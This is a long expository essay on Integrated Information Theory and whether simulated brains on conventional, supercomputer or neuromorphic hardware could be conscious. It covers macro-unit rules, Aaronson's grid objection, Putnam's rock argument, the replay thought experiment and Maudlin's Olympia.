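A and B can be grouped into one macro unit that is on only when both of them are, and C and D can be grouped the same way. If the C-D unit is on, the A-B unit has a 79% or 92% chance of being on next, depending on its own present state. If the C-D unit is off, the chance is below 3%. The macro units behave much like two units copying each other, and together they have a φ<sub>s</sub> of 1.004. Coarse-graining helps here because it merges many improbable small-scale states into a few probable large-scale ones.

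Averaging works badly for neurons and electronics because their parts have specialised jobs, and *black-boxing* suits them better. The state of a black box is the state of one output part at one chosen moment, and the analysis ignores the states of its other parts. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) illustrates this with three XOR gates, each of which turns on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Every gate sends its output to the other two through relay units that copy it, so a signal takes two updates to get from one gate to the next.

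If we examine the nine units separately, a relay that is off doesn't tell us what its gate will do, because this also depends on the gate's other relay. Only the three gates contribute mechanisms, and each of those concerns only the relays next to it. But suppose we put each gate in a box with its two incoming relays and look at every second update. Any two boxes now jointly determine the third, and Φ rises from 0.25 to 1.875. (In 2018, Φ measured how much a partition changed the whole cause-effect structure, so these values aren't comparable with the Φ of PQRS.)

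Another of their examples, closer to a computer, has 55 NOR gates, which are on only when all their inputs are off, arranged in five groups of eleven. Each group takes four updates to compute the majority of three inputs. Φ was 0.453 for the separate gates, 0.080 when they were grouped into 20 AND and OR gates, and 2.333 for the five majority units. It was zero for most other groupings. This supports the objection, since the grain with the highest Φ is the one an engineer would choose to describe what the circuit computes. IIT therefore allows a machine made of logic gates to exist at a coarser grain than its gates.

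The 2025 revision of φ<sub>s</sub> makes it harder for some macro units to have a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than the small units that compose them. *Intrinsic units* gives the example of a pair of small units that each have about a 5% chance of being on next, or 95% if both are on now. Before the revision, the pair has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.005 as two units and 0.788 as one macro unit. But when the macro unit is off, it is 99.7% certain to stay off, so the revised formula limits its φ<sub>s</sub> to about 0.004. Mayner and colleagues found that the macro unit has the higher φ<sub>s</sub> in this example only if the 5% is replaced by a figure between 9.6% and 50%. Applying their limit to the coarse-graining example reduces the macro φ<sub>s</sub> from 1.004 to about 0.02, which is less than the small units' 0.044. Macro units can still have the higher φ<sub>s</sub> under the revision, but only if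 they are not too predictable.

### What IIT requires of a macro unit

Any group of transistors could be called a unit, so IIT has to restrict the choice. IIT 4.0 and *Intrinsic units* require a macro unit to be *irreducible within*. Its parts, treated as a system, must have a φ<sub>s</sub> above zero and higher than that of any other admissible system built from some or all of them at the same or a finer timescale. Unlike a complex, the unit does not also need a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than larger or partly overlapping systems.

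Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with four small units in a square, where each unit strongly influences its horizontal neighbour and has no effect on its vertical one. A vertical pair does not qualify as a macro unit, because it has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero while each small unit alone has 0.024. Adding a very weak vertical connection raises the pair's φ<sub>s</sub> to 0.005, but the pair still does not qualify because either unit alone has a higher value. It qualifies only if the vertical connection is strong.

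A macro unit must also have exactly two states. Marshall and colleagues think further states would bring in distinctions that belong to the smaller parts. A macro unit's state could therefore be whether a simulated neuron is firing, but not the neuron's stored voltage, which has a huge number of possible values.

Finally, no part can belong to two macro units in the same system. The 2018 paper by Marshall and colleagues gives a reason functionalists can accept: if macro units could overlap, one could say that every open physical system implements any computation. *Intrinsic units* extends the rule to the background, the parts outside the system. Over a long update, background parts can carry signals between macro units, but each can do so for only one macro unit. If other macro units also send signals to that part, the analysis replaces those signals with noise.

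Nobody could try every possible grouping of 117 units. Even when two small units form a macro unit that lasts one update, there are 14 ways to decide which of their joint states count as "on". With four small units, there are 65,534. Most groupings therefore have to be ruled out by the rules for forming macro units, without testing each one.

### Grouping the parts of the 117-unit computer

Findlay and colleagues conclude that the computer and its target are not equivalent in experience, so they must hold that every grouping that would reproduce PQRS fails. The rules explain why the most natural groupings fail.

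We could take the four data registers as units that last eight updates and leave everything else in the background. The clock and the program cause no difficulty, because they don't depend on the registers. The multiplexer causes difficulty because it carries the influence of every simulated unit on every other. If we assign it to P′, noise replaces the signals it receives from Q′, R′ and S′, and those three registers can no longer affect one another through it. Dividing the multiplexer into pieces doesn't help much, because finding the right entry in the stored matrix still means combining all four registers' digits somewhere. The 2018 rules lead to the same conclusion more simply, because they hold the background fixed, so no signal gets through the multiplexer.

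Alternatively, we could put the multiplexer inside the macro units. But there is only one, and it can't belong to four of them.

An engineer could avoid this by building four multiplexers. Each register could then form a group with its own multiplexer and buffer, without the groups overlapping. These groups would closely resemble the black boxes around the XOR gates, but they would have trouble meeting the requirement to be irreducible within. While the clock is blocking the buffer, nothing else in the group affects the register, so the group's φ<sub>s</sub> is zero at the grain of single updates. A register that keeps its digit by copying itself has a higher φ<sub>s</sub> alone. Choosing longer updates for the parts of the group might close the loop, but the group's φ<sub>s</sub> would still have to exceed the register's.

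The 24 small complexes do pass the test, because a complex has a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than any set within it, so one could try to use them as the units of a larger system. However, their borders follow the computer's wiring, and there is no reason to expect them to match the four units of PQRS.

This reasoning excludes the groupings someone would naturally propose, but by itself it doesn't prove that every possible grouping fails. Even an admissible grouping would still need a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than any other admissible system that shares its parts.

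### One adder and sixty thousand neurons

Hill and Tononi's program faces the same problem on a larger scale. The 64 memory cells that hold neuron 1,000's voltage don't form a macro unit by themselves, so we could add the arithmetic circuits that turn the old voltage into the new one. But if the program runs on a single core, the updates for all 60,600 neurons use those same circuits, and only one neuron's macro unit can include them.

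*Intrinsic units* requires a macro unit to keep the same parts throughout its update, so the adder cannot belong to neuron 1,000 while the computer is processing that neuron and then to neuron 1,001. A simulated neuron's update lasts at least one full time step of the model, and the computer uses the adder for every neuron in that time.

The rule is meant to prevent counting the same causal power more than once. A functionalist can object that the adder performs separate additions for each of the 60,600 neurons in one time step, so counting each addition once doesn't count any power twice. This is a good objection if causal power belongs to events, but IIT assigns it to lasting units, whether active or silent. On that view, neuron 1,000 doesn't gain a causal power of its own by using the adder for a moment.

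Functionalists need some separation between parts too, for the reason given in the 2018 paper, but a separate place to store each neuron's state is enough, and the program provides that. IIT also requires separate parts to carry each neuron's influence on the others. Much of the disagreement about simulated brains depends on whether this requirement is justified. The support for it so far comes from an argument about what it takes for something to exist.

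### Where the rule comes from, and whether neurons pass it

Marshall and colleagues derive the rule by applying the integration and exclusion postulates to units as well as to whole systems. They acknowledge that earlier versions of IIT imposed no such requirement on units. The 2018 version tested a system by making cuts between its smallest parts, even if the cuts went through a macro unit. Unconnected parts would fail that test however they were grouped. Marshall and colleagues replaced it because they think a system of macro units should be tested at the level of those units.

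The history gives little support to the suspicion that defenders of IIT added the rule to keep computers out. The 2018 test already stopped people from building an integrated system out of disconnected parts, and the ban on overlapping units is at least as old.

The derivation is still weaker than it looks, because even if a unified experience requires an irreducible system, it takes a further reason to require that each unit be irreducible too. Marshall and colleagues call this requirement a logical prerequisite for belonging to a complex, and argue that things that barely interact can't make up a real unit. That is a reasonable view about what exists, but it doesn't come from experience. Someone who thinks a unit only needs a stable causal role can accept all the axioms and reject the requirement.

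The 2018 paper makes black-boxing seem natural by introducing it with a schematic neuron, in which signals travel from the synapses to the cell body and then to the place where spikes begin. Taken literally, this neuron is a one-way chain with a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero, so it would fail the newer rule.

Real neurons have a better chance, because electric current flows both ways along their membranes and spikes can travel back into the dendrites. But a neuron would also need a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than any admissible system made from its channels and molecules, and nobody has measured this. Neurons also share some of their surroundings. A single astrocyte, a type of support cell, touches the synapses of many neurons, but as background it could carry signals for only one of them. This probably matters less than the shared multiplexer, because neurons influence each other mainly through their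 own synapses, while the computer's simulated units can do so only through the multiplexer.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) considers the possibility that the brain's units are not neurons but minicolumns, groups of typically 100 to 1,000 neurons. If so, neither single neurons nor larger regions could be units of the same complex. *Intrinsic units* suggests that minicolumns might update about every 30 milliseconds, roughly the shortest interval at which people can tell that two stimuli aren't simultaneous. Each minicolumn would have only two states, so a change in the timing or rate of its neurons' spikes would affect experience only if it changed some minicolumn's state.

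This possibility makes it harder to compare brains with computers. Tononi and Koch contrasted a neuron's thousands of connections with a logic gate's few, but the important comparison may be between minicolumns and some larger part of a machine. Defenders of IIT can infer that some grouping of the brain's parts satisfies the theory's rules, because people are conscious and IIT says that only such groupings are. They have no independent way to check what IIT concludes about a computer. If the rules were slightly too strict, a conscious computer might fail them even though the brain passed, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

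### Stable patterns and several grains

Kanai and Ma also reject arbitrary groupings, but they give a different account of which large-scale states belong to the system itself. On their account, physical causes within the system must produce its transitions between large-scale states, and interventions must change those transitions in a regular way. The present large-scale state, together with the inputs and interventions, must determine the next one. Kanai and Ma do not require the parts underlying each state to be irreducible, and they accept clocked memory cells as the physical basis of a simulated variable. The four data registers, read once per cycle with the program fixed, seem to meet these conditions.

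The pattern in the registers doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If an experimenter set Q′ to a different value, the other registers would change as the target's units would, whatever she called them. A defender of IIT would answer that a reliable pattern is not an extra thing with causal power of its own. Marshall and colleagues allow that levels of organization other than the intrinsic one can be essential for understanding how a system works, but they call the units at those levels "extrinsic" and deny that they exist from the system's own point of view. Both sides therefore accept that the pattern is there, and they disagree about what existing from a system's own point of view requires.

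Kanai and Ma's account can also apply to several grains of the same machine. They treat which grains matter for consciousness as a separate question, so their definition leaves open whether experience could occur at more than one grain. IIT's exclusion postulate rules this out. *Only what exists can cause* explains that if minicolumns and single neurons both counted as units over the same tissue, their causal power would be "multiplied for free".

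Marshall and colleagues think exclusion explains why individual brains are conscious but nations are not, and why a person watching a film is aware of motion but not of single neurons firing. Neither example is strong evidence for exclusion. Nobody can check whether a nation is conscious, so the first relies on intuition. A theory that ties a person's experience to large-scale computation would also predict that she doesn't notice individual spikes, without implying that nothing else in her head is conscious. If there were a second experience at another grain, it might be unable to affect what she says. The better argument for exclusion is that it avoids the conclusion that every brain contains many overlapping conscious subjects.

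If someone dropped exclusion across grains but kept the rest of IIT, the 24 small complexes would no longer compete with a larger-scale complex in the same hardware. But this wouldn't recover PQRS, because the groups standing for P, Q, R and S would still have to be irreducible within, and they would still share one multiplexer.

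## From the small computer to processors, supercomputers and neuromorphic chips

A computer with millions of processor cores doesn't have to process every simulated neuron with the same multiplexer or adder. IIT's case against the 117-unit computer depends heavily on such shared machinery, so it could be weaker for the machines that run the largest brain simulations today. Nobody has calculated the complexes of such a machine, so the case against it has to rest on features it shares with the small computer.

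### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute, Koch's institute, presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), which took part, describes almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. The title of the team's paper, as cited in the university's Japanese announcement, gives 9 million neurons, which works out to about 2,900 synapses per neuron.

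The mouse simulation has about 150 times as many neurons as Hill and Tononi's model, and each one is more detailed. A neuron is a tree of connected compartments, and the program tracks ion flows and membrane voltage within them, as the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains. Such a model could include the coupling between the two ends of a layer 5 cell, which the Hill-Tononi model leaves out. One simulated second takes about 32 seconds to compute, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

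GeekWire (2025) reports that Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion calculations a second. It has nearly 159,000 processors with 48 computing cores each, or about 7.6 million in total. If a program spread nine million neurons evenly over these cores, each would handle one or two neurons, while a single core running the Hill-Tononi model would handle 60,600.

With that arrangement, nearly every neuron would have its own adders, registers and memory, in a fixed place, for as long as the simulation ran. A defender of IIT could therefore no longer object that thousands of neurons take turns using the same adder. The compartments of a neuron would still share the core's arithmetic hardware, but this matters less because a macro unit only has to represent the whole neuron.

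Two obstacles would remain. First, a core would have to be irreducible within. But cores consist of modules with fairly narrow connections between them, so some small circuit inside a core would probably have a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than the whole core. Second, the routers in the network between cores pass on spikes for many neurons, and under IIT's rules a background part can carry signals for only one macro unit. The routers would therefore cause the same problem as the small computer's multiplexer.

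### What a modern processor adds

A commercial processor still has a clock, which drives the other circuits and is only slightly affected by them. Many processors slow their clocks when they get hot, and how hot they get depends on what they are calculating. This feedback is weak and very slow compared with one tick of the clock. It's unlikely to make the chip one large complex, but it means the one-way argument no longer guarantees a φ<sub>s</sub> of exactly zero for the chip as a whole.

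Memory provides better support for IIT's conclusion. Most of a computer's transistors are in its memory, and memory cells influence one another only through the processor, over a connection that is tiny compared with the memory. Adding memory therefore adds more cells that are isolated in this way.

Running many cores in parallel doesn't by itself help the functionalist much either. The links between cores are sparse compared with the connections inside them, so a million cores would form many more small complexes, with no obvious reason for them to merge.

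Caches are harder to assess. A cache is a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits that keeps copies of recently used data. The voltage of neuron 1,000 may be in main memory at one moment and in a cache the next, and the two copies may differ for a while. A macro unit has to keep the same parts, so it can't be defined as whichever memory currently holds the voltage.

But caches also let data affect timing, which never happened in the 117-unit computer. The data a program has just used determine what is in the cache, and so how long the next read takes. Other circuits predict which branch the program will follow, or select among dozens of waiting instructions, and correct errors within a few ticks. If a processor contains a complex much richer than those in the small computer, a plausible place to look for it is in these control circuits, which would work in much the same way whatever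 the program was computing.

### Why nobody can calculate φs for such a machine

Researchers cannot measure even the transition probability matrix of a brain, because they cannot set every neuron to every possible state. Marshall and colleagues point out that one can derive a computer's matrix from its design and look up any row as needed. The difficult part is then searching through states, partitions, candidate sets and grains.

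The numbers grow much faster than the machine:

| On-off units | States | Ways to divide the units into two or more parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 115,974 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 117 | about 1.7 × 10<sup>35</sup> | about 10<sup>141</sup> |

The number of candidate sets is one less than the number of states, and each set with more than one unit needs its own search through partitions. The right-hand column doesn't include the choice of direction for each cut, so the real total is larger. A single Fugaku processor has almost nine billion transistors. If each is on or off, the number of possible states has more than two and a half *billion* digits.

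Faster computers would not solve this. Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, conjectured that even approximating an earlier version of Φ is NP-hard. If so, no known method could approximate it for all large systems in a reasonable time, even when each unit has only a few inputs. Marshall and colleagues propose approximations and would first measure their errors on small networks. They acknowledge that existing shortcuts can't be relied on to test the theory.

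Even an incomplete search can prove that a set's φ<sub>s</sub> is zero. As with the one-way pair, finding a single partition that makes no difference is enough, however large the set. Proving that a set's φ<sub>s</sub> is high is much harder, because one must show that no partition gives a low value. This difference favours people who want to show that a machine is not conscious.

For a processor, though, one would have to find such a partition for every large set of parts, including sets without the clock. Bottlenecks give us reason to expect low Φ in sets that straddle them, but we can infer little from them about the densest circuit on either side. We also can't use the small computer's maximum Φ of 6 to estimate the Φ of a circuit with a million transistors.

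Marshall and colleagues nevertheless conclude that standard digital architectures don't support a complex with high Φ. This is a reasonable expectation for Fugaku, but nobody has calculated the Φ described as "negligible" or put an upper limit on it.

### Neuromorphic machines

Engineers call hardware *neuromorphic* if its design imitates the nervous system, even if only slightly. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has about a million small cores of the kind used in mobile phones. Each core runs ordinary software that updates its own batch of simulated neurons and sends spikes to other cores as short messages. Like a brain, the network sends many tiny messages at once, but each core still updates its neurons one after another on the same arithmetic circuits.

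Intel's research chip Loihi replaces the general-purpose software with circuits designed for updating neurons. The original version has 128 neuromorphic cores, and up to 1,024 neurons share the circuits of each one. The circuits signal to one another when they are ready instead of following a global clock, so the argument about clocks doesn't apply to Loihi, but the argument about shared machinery still does.

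In BrainScaleS, built at Heidelberg University, each neuron has its own physical circuit, and its membrane voltage is an actual voltage. Incoming current charges a capacitor and the voltage rises, so no processor has to calculate that neuron 1,000 has gone from −70 to −69.2 millivolts. The circuit's voltage covers a different range from a cell's and changes about a thousand times faster. When it reaches the threshold, the circuit emits a spike and resets. Each synapse has a small circuit too, but the spikes travel as digital messages with addresses, over lines that many neurons share.

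| Design | Does a simulated neuron have its own parts? | How does it affect other neurons? | What IIT's defenders have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional processor | Memory only, unless it has a core to itself | Through shared arithmetic, memory and buses | Almost no consciousness |
| SpiNNaker | Memory only; it shares a core | Through software and shared routers | No separate analysis |
| Loihi | Memory only; it shares specialised circuits | Through shared circuits and routers | No separate analysis |
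| BrainScaleS | Yes, an analog circuit | Through its own synapse circuits, but also shared lines | Marshall and colleagues name it as a possible test platform |

IIT allows for a conscious silicon brain, but that doesn't settle whether any existing chip comes close to being one. Marshall and colleagues write that neuromorphic architectures lack the bottlenecks of a conventional computer. That is plausible for the neuron circuits of BrainScaleS but doubtful for its shared lines, and it hardly describes the cores of SpiNNaker.

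They propose to find out by building a model of a neuromorphic computer, programming it to simulate a small target, and comparing the cause-effect structures of the two. They think the neuromorphic computer might have almost no structure, a rich structure that matches the target's, or a rich structure unrelated to the target.

We would learn much more from this test than from another analysis of a conventional computer, but it is harder because a machine without bottlenecks requires the full search. The machines most likely to be conscious according to IIT are therefore those whose φ<sub>s</sub> is hardest to calculate.

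### Aaronson's objection and the conscious grid

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argued in 2014 that some very simple circuits would have more integrated information than a human brain, which is a more basic objection than the difficulty of the calculation.

His example uses polynomials. If the system's current state is the numbers 3 and 5, they define the polynomial 3 + 5*x*. The next state is the values of this polynomial at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, keeping only the remainders after division by 7. The values are 8 and 13, so the next state is 1 and 6. If the 3 had been a 4, the next state would have been 2 and 0, so changing one number changes both results.

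The version of Φ that Aaronson used divides a system into parts A and B and adds up the influence in each direction:

$$\Phi(A,B)=EI(A\to B)+EI(B\to A)$$

EI(A→B) is the entropy of B's next state when A's present state is random and B's is fixed. In the example, each direction contributes log<sub>2</sub> 7, for a total of 5.61 bits, the most that two such numbers could have. With *n* numbers and a large enough prime *p* in place of 7, every group of results also depends as strongly as possible on every group of inputs, so the system can't be divided into two parts that are only weakly connected.

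All the partitions then tie, and the definition didn't say which to choose. Aaronson broke the tie by making half of the results duplicates of the other half, which gives

$$\Phi=\frac{n}{2}\log_2 p$$

or half of all the information in the system. He noted the irony that he had raised the official Φ by making the system *less* integrated. With *n* at about 10<sup>14</sup>, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

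Aaronson argues that a network can have nearly the same property even if each node, like a real logic gate, connects to only a few others. Computer scientists call such a sparse network an *expander* if every large group of its nodes still has many links to the rest. Some error-correcting codes have this structure, with each result depending on only a few inputs.

The objection depends on the loops in Aaronson's system, where the results become the next inputs. If data passed through the decoding circuit only once, the circuit would be feedforward and its φ<sub>s</sub> would be zero under IIT. But an engineer could easily add such loops, and feeding a decoder its own output doesn't make it seem any more like a mind.

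Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi agreed that a large network of XOR gates could be conscious, and said that it didn't have to be an expander, since a flat square grid would be enough. Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows as the square root of the number of gates. Cutting a square of a million gates in half severs about a thousand links, while cutting a row of them in half severs only one, so the row's Φ stays tiny however long it gets.

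Tononi defended this result partly by arguing that common sense is a poor judge of scientific theories, as it was when people thought the Sun went round the Earth. He also tried to make the result seem less strange by pointing out that when we look at a blank wall, "the experience of empty 2D visual space is not at all empty", because we are aware of many places and of how near or far each is from the others. In his view, something physical has to account for those relations, and a grid has the right connections to do so. So the grid's experience would presumably be something like seeing empty space, without thoughts or wishes.

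Aaronson replied that a new definition of temperature can surprise us about unusual cases, but if it implies that boiling water is colder than ice, it defines something else. He thinks it's just as clear that an error-correcting code isn't conscious. He also accused Tononi of inconsistency for dismissing intuition about the grid while counting the unconscious cerebellum in IIT's favour, since the cerebellum might have an experience of its own that the rest of the brain can't report.

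A commenter on Aaronson's post offered what seems the best answer to this charge. People who lose their cerebellum go on reporting the same experiences, which is evidence that it isn't part of *their* consciousness, and IIT correctly predicts where the border lies. We have no such evidence about a grid. But if the evidence shows only that the cerebellum is no part of the patient's consciousness, it doesn't show that a system with low Φ has no experience of its own, which is the claim IIT needs for the simulated brain.

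Virgil Griffith, who spent six and a half years on IIT as Koch's doctoral student, agreed with Aaronson that high Φ could at most be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. IIT would then no longer imply that the grid is conscious, but a simulation on a low-Φ computer would still have no experience. Aaronson noted that, oddly, a brain simulation might still be conscious on a flat grid of gates but certainly would not be on a machine with a one-dimensional tape, although both would behave identically. He said he could accept this if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to, but he didn't think they did. Tononi can't treat Φ as merely necessary without giving up the identity between experience and cause-effect structure.

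The exact figures from 2014 no longer apply, because they are for an older version of Φ. Aaronson's system and an ideal XOR grid are also deterministic, so both should have a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero under the 2025 revision. This doesn't remove the objection, because the six-unit lattice remained a complex when Mayner and colleagues reanalysed it with noise, and one could make the gates of a large grid slightly unreliable. *What Is IIT?* (2018) counts Aaronson's example among the theory's problems.

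### High Φ for the wrong reasons

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch based their conjecture about computers partly on the small number of connections to each logic gate. The square grid weakens this reason, because its gates also have few connections. Low fan-in therefore can't guarantee low Φ, and the argument has to rest on bottlenecks and one-way connections, which a grid lacks.

It also follows that a computer could have a high Φ for reasons unrelated to the brain it simulates. Suppose an engineer adds a large, slightly noisy grid of gates to a processor, without connecting the grid to anything else, and runs the mouse simulation on the ordinary cores. If Tononi is right about grids, the chip now contains a substantial consciousness, but it isn't the mouse's and would be the same if the simulation stopped.

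Fugaku's processors are already linked in a six-dimensional grid. Tononi and Koch similarly wrote that if each computer on the Internet counted as a single unit, the connections could in principle be arranged to give the whole a high Φ, though the Internet doesn't work that way now. Under the newer rules, each of Fugaku's processors would have to be internally irreducible to count as a unit, which seems unlikely.

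So a high Φ in a machine running the mouse simulation wouldn't by itself show that the simulated cortex had an experience. We would also want to know whether the complex had a structure like that of a real mouse's cortex, and whether that structure disappeared when the same machine ran a weather forecast.

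## Whether the computer implements the circuit's causal structure or only describes it

Functionalism doesn't require a high Φ, but it does require the running program to give the computer the same causal organization as the cortex. Many people think no program could do this, because a simulation only describes the thing it simulates. Searle thought a simulated brain would be mindless for the same reason that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) thinks a computer can simulate the causes behind a mind without having them, just as a program can calculate how warm a furnace would make a house without heating anything.

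### Properties that survive simulation

Storms and furnaces show that some properties don't carry over to a simulation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) explains which ones do. He calls the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of, its *causal topology*. A property is an *organizational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane on the ground can keep its internal pattern without flying. Digestion isn't one, because metal parts could interact just as the stomach's parts do without breaking down any food. Counting is one, because a tollbooth can count coins with transistors or with brass levers.

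If consciousness is an organizational invariant, a simulation may be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues noted that Searle's comparison with a simulated storm assumes that consciousness is not such an invariant.

The functionalist's reply has the same weakness, because the example of counting doesn't show that experience is an organizational invariant. Chalmers has a good case that belief and learning are invariants, since he thinks we define them by their causes and effects. He grants that we don't define experience this way, and relies instead on a separate argument about replacing neurons one at a time.

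Searle also used a thought experiment to answer neuron-by-neuron simulation. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that has one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain and produces the right answers in Chinese. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese, and concluded that the pipes reproduced the pattern of firing without the brain's causal powers. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) also argues against computational theories of consciousness, but gives this sort of intuition no weight. Maudlin can't understand how pulses of water could produce a toothache, but he has the same difficulty with pulses in neurons.

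Even if consciousness depends on causal organization, a machine that only stored a description of the right organization would not be conscious. A functionalist therefore has to explain what a machine must do to have the organization itself.

### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock's physical states can be matched to a program's states so that they occur in the right order. If such a match is all it takes to implement a program, as one might first assume, then a rock could implement the four-cell ring that Findlay and colleagues simulated, which alternates between 0111 and 1101.

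Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore call every state it is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "0111", and every state during the other minutes "1101". Under this labelling, the rock alternates exactly as the ring does. The same method works for any run of any program without inputs, including a brain simulation. If running the right program were enough for a mind, every rock would have one, and Putnam took this to refute computational functionalism.

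Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, finds two faults in the argument. The rock's changes aren't reliable, since on a slightly warmer afternoon it would have gone through physical states that the scheme doesn't cover. The scheme also leaves out what would have happened from other starting points. The ring's rule requires 0111 to follow 0011, but nothing in the rock corresponds to 0011, because the ring never entered that state during the run. A system implements a program only if it would go on to the right next state *if* it were in any of the program's states.

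This isn't enough. Chalmers repairs Putnam's argument by adding a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each setting of the dial provides another starting point, so with the dial at 2, the clock's first tick can stand for 0011 and its second for 0111. If we add settings until every state of the ring has a counterpart, all the "ifs" become true. A clock and a dial therefore implement every program of this simple kind.

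Requiring the system to respond to inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Chalmers compares a device that answers 0 to every number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. If we give the first device a dial and a record of its inputs, we can match its states to those of the second. A system with such a record would implement every program that had the same input-output behaviour, and functionalism would hardly differ from the view that only behaviour matters.

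Chalmers's solution is to require the states to have parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each overall state is a list of smaller states, and each item must correspond to a separate physical region. A rock that implemented the ring would need one region each for W, X, Y and Z. An experimenter who switched off X's region in state 0111 would have to find W's and Y's regions changed a step later, with similar predictions holding for all 16 combinations. A system whose successor states were random would have a one in 16<sup>16</sup> chance of matching all 16, or about one in 18 billion billion. A program with 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each would impose at least 10<sup>1000</sup> such conditions.

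A system could still falsely qualify as an implementation if every part kept a record of what all the parts had been doing. But with three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length. Chalmers therefore admits that his definition allows some false implementations in theory, but none that anyone could build.

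The Hill-Tononi program meets this standard because each of its 60,600 neurons has its own memory cells, and the voltages in them would also develop correctly from other starting values. Chalmers worries that his standard may be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move a variable from place to place, so it has no region of its own. He suggests that a looser condition might be enough, or that one could first describe the machine, including the pointers that record where each variable is, and then relate that description to the program mathematically.

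### Replaying a brain

Putnam's rock has the right sequence of states without the right causes. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) use a thought experiment in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* to show that the same thing could happen in a brain. In their thought experiment, researchers record every spike of every neuron in someone's brain during an experience. Later, a device makes each neuron fire again at exactly the recorded times. Neurobiologists already trigger spikes this way in single neurons and small networks.

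During the replay, the device causes every spike, so one could block all the signals between neurons without changing when any of them fires. The tissue and its activity would be the same as before, but the neurons would no longer make each other fire. If the person had the experience again, spikes would be enough for consciousness without any interaction between neurons; if not, the interaction must matter.

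A defender of IIT and a functionalist who accepts Chalmers's account would both say that the replay lacks the experience, so they agree that reproducing a brain's activity is not enough. The defender of IIT has to say this because neurons that have no effects on one another can't form a complex. The functionalist would say it because the neurons no longer respond to each other and so no longer implement the computation.

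A programmer could save all the voltages in the Hill-Tononi model for one simulated second, then write a second program that copies each saved set into the same memory cells at the right time. The cells would go through exactly the same values, but the current voltages would no longer determine the later ones, because all of them would come from a file. The playback describes a run of the model without having the model's causal organization. Someone who calls the original simulation "merely virtual" therefore needs to explain why this difference between two physical processes doesn't matter.

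### Maudlin's Olympia

The replay seems to support Chalmers's demand that a system would have behaved correctly in other circumstances. Maudlin argues that this demand leads to a contradiction. He starts from three claims:

1. For any kind of experience, there is some program and input such that any machine running the program on that input has the experience.
2. No system has the experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
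3. An experience depends only on physical activity at the time, so an inert object that doesn't interact with the system can't create or destroy it.

A believer in computational theories of consciousness must accept the first two, and Maudlin thinks that the third is nearly inescapable.

Maudlin then designs a computer, which *Conscious Computations*, a reply to him, describes as made of pipes, tanks, water and a hose. An ordinary machine called Klara runs the program that supposedly produces, say, a toothache. Maudlin works out in advance everything Klara would do with one input. He then builds Olympia, which goes through the same states by moving along a prepared row of troughs, filling or emptying each in turn. Olympia is little more than a playback device and would do the wrong thing if the input were different, so by the second claim it has no toothache.

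Next, Maudlin puts a complete Klara beside each step. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* explains that a Klara takes over if anything differs from the expected input. Olympia would now respond correctly to every input, so she is running the program, and by the first claim she has a toothache. But the input is the expected one, so none of the Klaras does anything, and by the third claim they can't affect what Olympia feels. Yet if the machinery that starts the Klaras rusted solid, the toothache would have to vanish, even though every drop of water moved as before.

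Campero and colleagues summarize this kind of objection by calling computation "counterfactually loaded unlike consciousness", meaning that computation depends on what would have happened under other conditions and experience doesn't. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop similarly answers Chalmers by objecting to giving transitions that never happen a role in producing experience. He doesn't defend Putnam's claim that a rock implements every program.

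Kanai and Ma reply that unused possibilities count only if they belong to parts that are active during the actual run. At every step of a simulation, the computer reads and rewrites the memory cells that hold each simulated neuron's voltage, and those same cells would have produced a spike if the voltage had been higher. Olympia's Klaras are idle throughout the run, so on their view the Klaras' unused possibilities don't count.

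This reply is promising, but silent neurons are a problem for it. The Hill-Tononi program goes through neuron 1,000's list of connections only when that neuron fires. If the neuron never fires during some experience, its list is as idle as a Klara. The axon, or output fibre, of a silent neuron in a cortex is idle too. If idle parts don't count, cutting that axon wouldn't change the organization that matters. If they do count, we need another reason to exclude the Klaras.

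A better reason is that Olympia's states don't cause one another in the way the program requires. In a cortex, a neuron stays silent because of the input it receives, and its silence affects the neurons it connects to. In Olympia, the hose moves on to the next trough regardless of what the earlier ones contained. The Klaras ensure that she would have responded correctly to a different input, but they don't change what causes her states on the actual run. A functionalist can therefore deny that Olympia has the right organization, and reject Maudlin's first claim if "running the program" includes what Olympia does.

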